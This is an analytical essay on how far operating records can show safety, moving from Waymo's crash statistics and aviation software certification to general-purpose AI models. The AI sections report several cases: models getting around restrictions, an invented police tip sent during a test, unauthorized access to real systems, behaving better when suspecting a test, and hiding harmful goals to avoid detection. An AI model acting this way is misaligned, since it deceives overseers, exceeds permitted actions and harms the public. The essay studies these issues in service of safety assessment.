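Like the location-weighted human benchmark, a fleet's overall crash rate is an average of its rates in different conditions, weighted by the share of its miles driven in each. Suppose a fleet has 0.4 injury crashes per million miles in suburbs and 1.2 in city centres. In its first year, it drives 80% of its miles in suburbs, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.56. The next year, it drives only 40% there, and the overall rate rises by 57% to 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.88, although the cars are as safe as before in both places. Even if new software had cut both rates by 10%, the overall rate would have risen by 41%. A company could also lower its overall rate by adding miles in easier conditions.

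The mix of cities made little difference to the 68% reduction in crashes that Teoh and colleagues found. San Francisco accounted for 32% of Waymo's miles in their study but only 12% of the human miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives a reduction of 67%.

The mix of roads within each city may matter more. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None happened on roads with limits above 45, where human drivers had at least 20% of theirs. This suggests that Waymo's cars drove mostly on slower streets, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no mileage by speed limit. The total mileage therefore overstates how much evidence there is about fast suburban roads.

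### Five million miles on the freeway

Suppose a company has driven hundreds of millions of miles on city streets and then drives 5 million miles on freeways without a death. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its freeway death rate is 3 divided by 5 million, or 60 deaths per 100 million miles. That is about 55 times the national rate for all roads. The city miles don't lower this bound unless someone shows that the cars' safety on city streets carries over to freeways. Using freeway miles alone, the company would need to drive 272 million without a death to lower the bound to the national rate.

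The overall average could easily hide a serious freeway problem. If the cars caused 20 deaths per 100 million freeway miles, they would still have a 37% chance of causing none in 5 million. With 271.3 million street miles in the same record, freeways would make up less than 2% of the total, and freeway deaths would add only 0.36 per 100 million miles to the overall rate. If freeways grew to 30% of the fleet's driving, freeway deaths would add 6 per 100 million miles.

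Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 and resumed them in July, starting in Phoenix, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

The second suspension came after three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on November 5 and another tried the next day to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city that had them but kept testing with trained staff behind the wheel. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026)).

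In the earlier recall over construction zones, Waymo told NHTSA that one cause was that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. City driving would probably not have revealed this problem. A new type of road can bring new kinds of failure as well as changing how often familiar ones occur.

### What the published comparison leaves out

Waymo has expanded to new areas much faster than its published comparison has. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities in September. In November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported 13 operating areas and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reported 15, possibly because they define an area differently.

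| Place or condition | Waymo's driverless service in late 2026 | Included in the crash comparison to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Open | Yes |
| Dallas, Denver, Las Vegas, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, San Antonio, San Diego, Tampa | Open | No |
| Detroit | Testing | No |
| Freeways | Suspended | No |
| Rain and fog | Runs, with pauses in severe weather | Yes, but not the worst weather |
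| Snow | Under development in October 2025 | No |

Some of the missing cities had been open for months by June. Dallas had its first public riders in February, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo shows only cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison. This is reasonable for estimating rates, but it leaves out serious crashes in other cities. The fatal crash in Dallas in August 2026 won't be included until Waymo adds the city.

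The service areas also keep changing. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week across Los Angeles, the Bay Area, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A rate measured in Los Angeles up to June therefore covers a smaller area than the cars now serve there.

Waymo treats some new conditions as separate problems. In Dallas, it offered rides on city streets first and planned driverless freeway tests as the last step before offering freeway rides. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) said the company's cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that it was still working on snow. Waymo has since opened in Denver, which has snowy winters, and in October 2026 it began driverless testing in Detroit, which does too (Kast and Grainer (2026),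 in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*).

One winter will not produce many snowy miles. Suppose 100 cars each drive 1,000 miles a week for 20 weeks, with a tenth of those miles on snow. That gives 200,000 snowy miles. At Waymo's average benchmark crash rate, human drivers would be expected to have 0.75 injury crashes over that distance, with a 47% chance of having none. Snow probably raises the human rate, but even if it doubled, a winter with no injury crashes on snow would not be strong evidence that the cars were safer.

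Waymo's past miles don't include severe weather because the company stops driving in it. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on November 18, 2026 because of heavy rain and flooding (CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026)). It did so again on November 23 before a storm and exceptionally high tides, when officials were asking people to avoid unnecessary travel (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). Suspending service is a sensible way to avoid crashes, but the fleet then gathers no evidence about driving in storms. There is little evidence about ordinary rain either, since only 2 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads.

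### How the cars did in each new city

The best evidence that safety carries over is what happened when Waymo moved to new cities. The IIHS study and Waymo's own figures both give results by city:

| Area | IIHS: miles to 2024 | IIHS: all police-reportable crashes, compared with humans | IIHS: injury crashes, compared with humans | Waymo: miles to June 2026 | Waymo: injury crashes, compared with humans |
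|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 76% lower | 82% lower | 92.1 million | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 35% lower | 76% lower | 82.4 million | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 71% lower | 78% lower | 67.1 million | 65% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 3% higher | none, with 0.8 expected | 21.1 million | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | none | – | – | 8.6 million | 87% lower |

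Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, the apparent exception in the IIHS study, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with one more it would have been 55% above. The 95% interval runs from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate, so Waymo could be much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers there. IIHS also notes that the sample was small.

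Waymo's later Austin figures cover 38 times as many miles. Its cars had 11 injury crashes there, compared with about 68 expected of human drivers. These figures count only injury crashes, not all police-reportable ones, so they don't directly correct the earlier result. But they do show that the cars didn't injure people unusually often in Austin.

The choice of outcome also explains much of why San Francisco's reduction was only 35%. In the same IIHS data, injury crashes there were 76% lower, close to the reductions in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The rest of the gap between the two sources arises largely because they draw their human benchmarks from different areas and because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes.

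Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury-or-worse crashes in Atlanta, Austin and Los Angeles, but the evidence is strongest in Los Angeles and weakest in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of recording none in Atlanta.

A city's total can also conceal a higher crash rate early on. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 2.44 per million miles in 2023, only 10% below the human rate, and fell to 1.41 in 2024. The cars may have needed time to improve there, but the 2023 rate is based on only six crashes. If the true rate had been 1.41 all along, the chance of six or more crashes in 2023 would still have been 14%. The first months matter most to a city about to admit robotaxis, but they are the hardest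 to measure because there are so few crashes to count.

### Situations no car has met

Even in a familiar city, a car can encounter something no car in the fleet has encountered before. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that such surprises may have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of them are of kinds that are each extremely rare. If so, fixing one kind at a time would barely make the cars safer.

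Suppose two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Over 271.3 million miles, each fleet would meet about 271 surprises.

The first fleet would probably have met about 93 of its 100 kinds of dangerous surprise. If engineers fixed all of those, the cars would meet a dangerous surprise only once every 15 million miles. The second fleet would have met less than 0.3% of its kinds, and fixing those would leave the danger almost unchanged.

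The two fleets have the same number of surprises over the same distance, but the first has many repeats and the second almost none. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses this difference. If a fleet has met n surprises, and n₁ of them belong to kinds it has met exactly once, then

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / n

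The reason is that if we set aside each surprise in turn and look for another of the same kind among the rest, the only ones without a match are those whose kind occurred once. In the example above, about 18 of the first fleet's 271 surprises would be one-offs, which gives a 7% chance that the next surprise is of a new kind. For the second fleet, the chance would be nearly 100%.

Suppose a fleet finds 40 strange objects in the road over 2 million miles: 15 mattresses, 12 ladders, 8 sofas and 5 things it has seen only once, such as a canoe. The chance that the next object is of a new kind is about 5/40, or 12.5%. New kinds therefore appear about once every 400,000 miles, so a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would initially meet about ten a week.

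The estimate assumes that surprises occur independently and that conditions stay the same, so it can't predict what the cars will meet in their first snowstorm. If seven cars drive into the same roadworks, the seven encounters should count as one surprise. Otherwise, that kind of surprise will look familiar. The answer also depends on how finely engineers sort the surprises, because a blue canoe and a red one could count as one kind or two. Finally, the fleet may never log a surprise if its software mistakes an unfamiliar object for a familiar one and nothing happens.

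A surprise also doesn't necessarily cause a crash. A car can stop for a canoe without recognising it, and human drivers meet strange things too. Waymo replies to this kind of worry that its fleet regularly deals with difficult situations, such as pedestrians appearing from behind parked cars, and that its crash rates would not be so low if it couldn't. That is a good answer for injuries in the cities it has measured, because the measured rate already includes the rare surprises that occurred there. It is weaker for conditions the cars have not driven in, and for deaths, because a few kinds of surprise the cars haven't met could greatly change a very low death rate.

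### Learning from several cities at once

Waymo's results across cities are a better argument than its total mileage that its safety would carry over to new places. The company has repeatedly expanded to new cities, and in all five areas with published results, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also argues that its record supports its approval process for new areas as well as new releases.

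Counting each area only as a pass or fail discards most of the evidence. After five passes in five areas, the chance of failure in the next city could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Fourteen passes in fourteen areas would lower that upper limit to 19%. A hierarchical model does better because it also uses how similar the results are across areas.

In such a model, each city has its own true crash rate, and these rates vary around a common average. For city j, with mⱼ miles and a true rate λⱼ, the model is

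crashes in city j ~ Poisson(λⱼ × mⱼ)

log λⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ sets the typical rate and τ measures how much rates differ between cities beyond chance. A mile driven in Phoenix is as informative about Denver's rate as a mile driven in Denver if τ is zero, but almost useless for estimating it if τ is very large.

Waymo's cars had 52 injury crashes in Phoenix, 55 in the Bay Area, 58 in Los Angeles, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. Fitting a simple version of the model to these counts gives a typical rate of 0.68 per million miles and a τ of about 0.13, meaning true rates typically differ from the average by about 13%. The 95% prediction interval for a new city runs from 0.41 to 1.13. The top of that range is 42% below Phoenix's human benchmark of 1.95, which is the lowest human benchmark among the five cities.

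On these figures, the 271.3 million miles driven elsewhere predict the new city's injury rate about as precisely as 55 million miles driven there would. But five cities are too few to estimate τ well. If τ were 0.3, which the counts don't rule out, the same miles would be equivalent to only about 12 million miles in the new city.

The result also depends on which rate the model predicts for a new city. Applying the model to Waymo's rate as a fraction of the human rate gives a typical reduction of 81%, but the prediction interval runs from 98% below the human rate to about 60% above it. The interval is so wide because human injury rates differ more than threefold between the five areas, while Waymo's rates hardly vary. It is therefore better to predict Waymo's own crash rate and then compare it with the new city's human benchmark.

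Either way, the model assumes that the new city resembles a random draw from the same group as the old ones. This is plausible for San Diego or Tampa in good weather, but not for Detroit in January, because none of the five cities provides evidence about snow and Waymo did not choose its first cities at random. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to future locations.

The model has almost no data on deaths. Even adding crashes with serious injuries brings Waymo's total to only three, too few to estimate how much the rate varies between cities. It is reasonable to expect few injuries on a new city's ordinary streets, but a prediction about deaths there has to rely on the low injury rate and on engineering evidence.

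## Can operating experience certify other AI systems?

Aircraft engineers had to deal with very rare failures long before robotaxi companies did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the most frequently quoted requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. That figure officially excludes software faults, which they thought unreasonable because regulators who put numbers on other risks should put one on software too. They then asked how anyone could show that a program met the requirement.

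### A billion hours without a failure

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate, and an observer who starts with no opinion about that rate sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that the observer should then give it this chance of running for another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. The result is similar in classical statistics. A billion hours without a failure gives 63% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours, and 95% confidence requires about 342,000 years without a failure.

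Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one in ten billion per hour. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With ten copies, about the most they thought a test programme could afford, the first failure would take an average of 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years.

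The aviation requirement is still sensible. Littlewood and Strigini note that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flying hours over the fleet's life, so the operators could retire every aircraft without learning whether the software had met the requirement.

Fixing faults during the test doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli took an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen as researchers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue. Reaching their target would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Strong prior beliefs can make up for limited testing, as in conservative Bayesian inference, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who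 can test a program for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours only by believing so before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini still held this view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but they denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so it now mattered more whether the test equipment was trustworthy.

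### "Proven in use"

Engineers rely on operating experience, and safety standards have rules for it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, lets a company reuse software that was not developed to the standard if the software is "proven in use". A specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), allows this only for the two lowest of four safety levels. The company must document the combinations of inputs the software will receive in its new use and show that they occurred with the same relative frequency in the old one. The hardware must also be identical. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) adds that users need records of operating hours and software revisions, and a formal system for collecting failures and separating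 dangerous ones from safe ones.

The number of failure-free operating hours needed depends on the safety level. Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) gives 3 million hours for the second-lowest level and 300 million for the highest, both at 95% confidence. According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the hours needed by 60%.

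It can be harder to show that the hours are relevant. Ladkin describes a program whose developer assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Operating records from places without jamming would not have revealed this dependence, however long they were.

In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls evaluating, for the US nuclear regulator, a company's claim that its software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Even if nobody had missed a failure, 50 years at a single installation would show with 95% confidence only that the software fails less than once every 17 years on average. Records from many installations would support a stronger claim.

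Waymo's record would not count as "proven in use" because both the software and the streets have changed, but it is still strong evidence of fewer injuries. A statistical argument can remain valid after some changes, as long as someone can check the effects of those changes.

### What a valid claim needs

The driving record suggests seven conditions for a safety claim based on operating experience. A system can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

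| Condition | How far driverless cars meet it |
|---|---|
| Someone can count the exposure | Well. Miles are easy to count, though some are riskier than others and most companies don't publish theirs. |
| People notice and report the harm | Well for deaths and serious injuries, but not for harms outside the crash data, such as a delayed ambulance. |
| A benchmark exists | Well for injuries, after corrections for location and unreported crashes. Local rates of fatal crashes are less certain. |
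| The system stays the same | Poorly. Waymo replaces its software within weeks or months. |
| Its use stays the same | Partly. The cars keep driving familiar streets but also move into new cities, roads and weather. |
| Failures do not cluster | Well for crashes so far, but dozens or hundreds of cars have stalled at once. |
| One failure can do only limited harm | Well for a fault that affects one car at a time. Nobody knows the limit for a fleet-wide failure. |

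Claims about injuries remain sound despite the weak points because injuries are common enough that a much worse software release would show up in the data within weeks. Deaths are too rare to expose a bad release that quickly.

Certifying an AI system from operating experience also assumes that nobody is attacking the system and that it doesn't alter its own future inputs. Either assumption can fail. An attacker can pick an input that almost never occurred in the past, and an AI model that writes much of the code it will later have to repair gradually changes the inputs it receives.

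### What is a mile for a general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI models answer questions, write text and code, and, as agents, carry out whole tasks with software tools. Developers can count uses precisely, but they have to decide what a use is, because a one-line question and a day of unattended programming could each count as one.

The choice of unit can make the same behaviour look negligible or common. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of a report on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates per completion (one response from the model). Monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, but an agent can produce hundreds of completions in one task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and cases were independent, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one case. At the same rate, a billion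 completions would contain about 100,000 cases.

A human benchmark is even harder to find. Human drivers do the same job as robotaxis on the same streets, and police record many of their crashes. Nobody has a comparable count of the harm that human assistants, programmers and advisers cause per task, and no person does the same mixture of work as a general-purpose AI system. Narrow jobs are easier to compare. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. An average worker's record is hardly a useful standard for judging the risk of a catastrophe.

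The models and their uses also change quickly, as developers release new versions and customers connect them to new tools and trust them with longer tasks. Ladkin argues that the full sequence of inputs a computer operating system receives between start-up and shutdown is unlikely ever to repeat, so past operation covers only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Long conversations with an AI model hardly ever repeat either. An analyst can still treat conversations as random draws from a stable mix, but one popular new use could change that mix.

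Failures are likely to cluster because every copy of a model is the same. A prompt that defeats the safeguards in one conversation will probably work in many others, and people can share it online. One failure may also cause harm with no obvious limit. A car crash usually hurts a few people, while decisive help with a biological weapon could hurt a great many.

### Harm that nobody noticed

When a robotaxi injures someone, the person hurt can report it, and there are often witnesses and a police report, but the only trace of harm from an AI model may be a log entry.

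On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during a test. The test required it to make up and perform tasks on random web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip ended up as spam, and no investigator received it.

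According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its own logs 72 days later, on September 28. The police called the delay "unacceptable". When Anthropic disclosed the case in October, it said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

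The false tip came from a test, not customer use, and seems to have done little damage. But for ten weeks, anyone counting incidents would have counted that run as harmless. In July, Anthropic had disclosed more serious cases, in which some of its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's review covered more than 141,000 test runs. Even that many runs are useful as safety evidence only if someone checks them for harm.

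The effect of missed harm is easy to calculate. If monitoring catches a share d of harmful events, n uses with no detected event put the 95% upper bound on the rate at about

3 / (d × n)

If monitoring catches one event in ten, a clean record gives an upper bound on the event rate ten times as high as it would if monitoring caught every event. If harm takes ten weeks to come to light, only the first 16 weeks of a model's 26 weeks in use can be counted as clean, and the developer may replace the model before the rest can be counted.

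### A billion uses without a catastrophe

Suppose people use an AI model a billion times and none of those uses leads to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the catastrophe rate is below about 3 per billion uses, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about three catastrophes a year at a billion uses a year, or 30 at 10 billion. These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts.

To show that catastrophes would happen less than once a century at a billion uses a year, the developer would need to demonstrate a rate below 1 in 100 billion uses. That takes 300 billion uses without a catastrophe, or 300 years. More customers would not shorten this time, because at 10 billion uses a year the record would grow ten times as fast, but the rate would also have to be ten times lower.

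Rapid growth makes past use a worse guide. If use doubles every year, next year's uses will roughly equal all previous uses combined. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knew nothing else would put the chance of getting through next year without a catastrophe at only about 50%. Hardly anyone would accept that forecast, because we also know things such as what the model can do and what else would have to go wrong. Most of our confidence comes from that knowledge rather than from the billion uses.

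### What developers infer from deployment

Anthropic has used deployment experience as evidence on whether its models pursue harmful goals of their own. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed models the company had already deployed and judged the risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report.

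Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, sets out in detail the argument from experience, which Anthropic calls a "continuity argument". Anthropic believes its earlier models could not reliably hide harmful goals across so many uses. If they had been pursuing such goals consistently, the company would expect to have seen warning signs after release, and it saw none. It infers that its development process tends to produce models without such goals, and that this is some evidence about the next model.

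Anthropic gives the argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview is a bigger advance over its predecessor than earlier models were. It also says the argument would fail if a model decided that it couldn't risk detection and so behaved well for many months, even after public release. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for its earlier models. Its overall verdict on Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models", also rests on tests of the model and on monitoring of its training and use.

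What a clean record shows depends mainly on how likely a model with harmful goals would be to show warning signs. Driving has no real equivalent, because crashes aren't deliberately concealed by the car's software. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful goals. If such a model would show warning signs 90% of the time, a clean record lowers that probability to about 1%. If it would show them only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 9%. If it would never show them, a clean record of any length is no evidence, and the probability stays at 10%.

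Continuity also means treating each new model as another trial of the same development process, an argument that Littlewood and Strigini had examined. Someone who starts with no opinion about a process, and sees it succeed n times out of n, should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten safe models, the estimated chance that the eleventh is safe is 92%. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is least certain when it is much more capable than they were.

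Operating experience is more useful as a check on tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tended to follow safety expectations more closely when it suspected it was being tested, according to the news site Upstox. Anthropic said it could still learn about important problems, partly because it had observed the model in pilot deployments. Pilot use can reveal behaviour that a model avoids when it suspects a test, although a small pilot will probably miss anything rare.

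### Where experience is strong evidence

The road record of driverless cars is a good reason not to dismiss operating experience. It gives strong evidence about injuries, even though the software and streets change, because injuries are frequent and visible.

Some harms from AI models are frequent enough that the developer of a popular service could measure their rate far faster than a robotaxi company can measure its crash rate. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes a file in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and customers give it a million tasks a day. One day would bring about 1,000 deletions, enough to measure the rate to within about 6%. If an update raised the rate by 20%, the next day's count would almost certainly show it. Frequent updates are therefore much less of a problem for this kind of claim than for claims about driving. The developer could also give human programmers a sample of the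 same tasks and count their mistakes for comparison.

The developer would need good records. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that would help for the safety monitors in self-driving cars. It records the software version, inputs and driving conditions for each decision, and analysts later add whether the decision was right. Zhao and colleagues expect machine learning to make operating evidence more important, because engineers can't use most established methods to check machine-learning software.

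An AI system's rate of everyday mistakes predicts catastrophes less well than the rate of road injuries predicts road deaths, because everyday mistakes and catastrophes have fewer causes in common. An agent that almost never deletes the wrong file might still help a skilled attacker, because avoiding accidents and refusing a dangerous request are different abilities.
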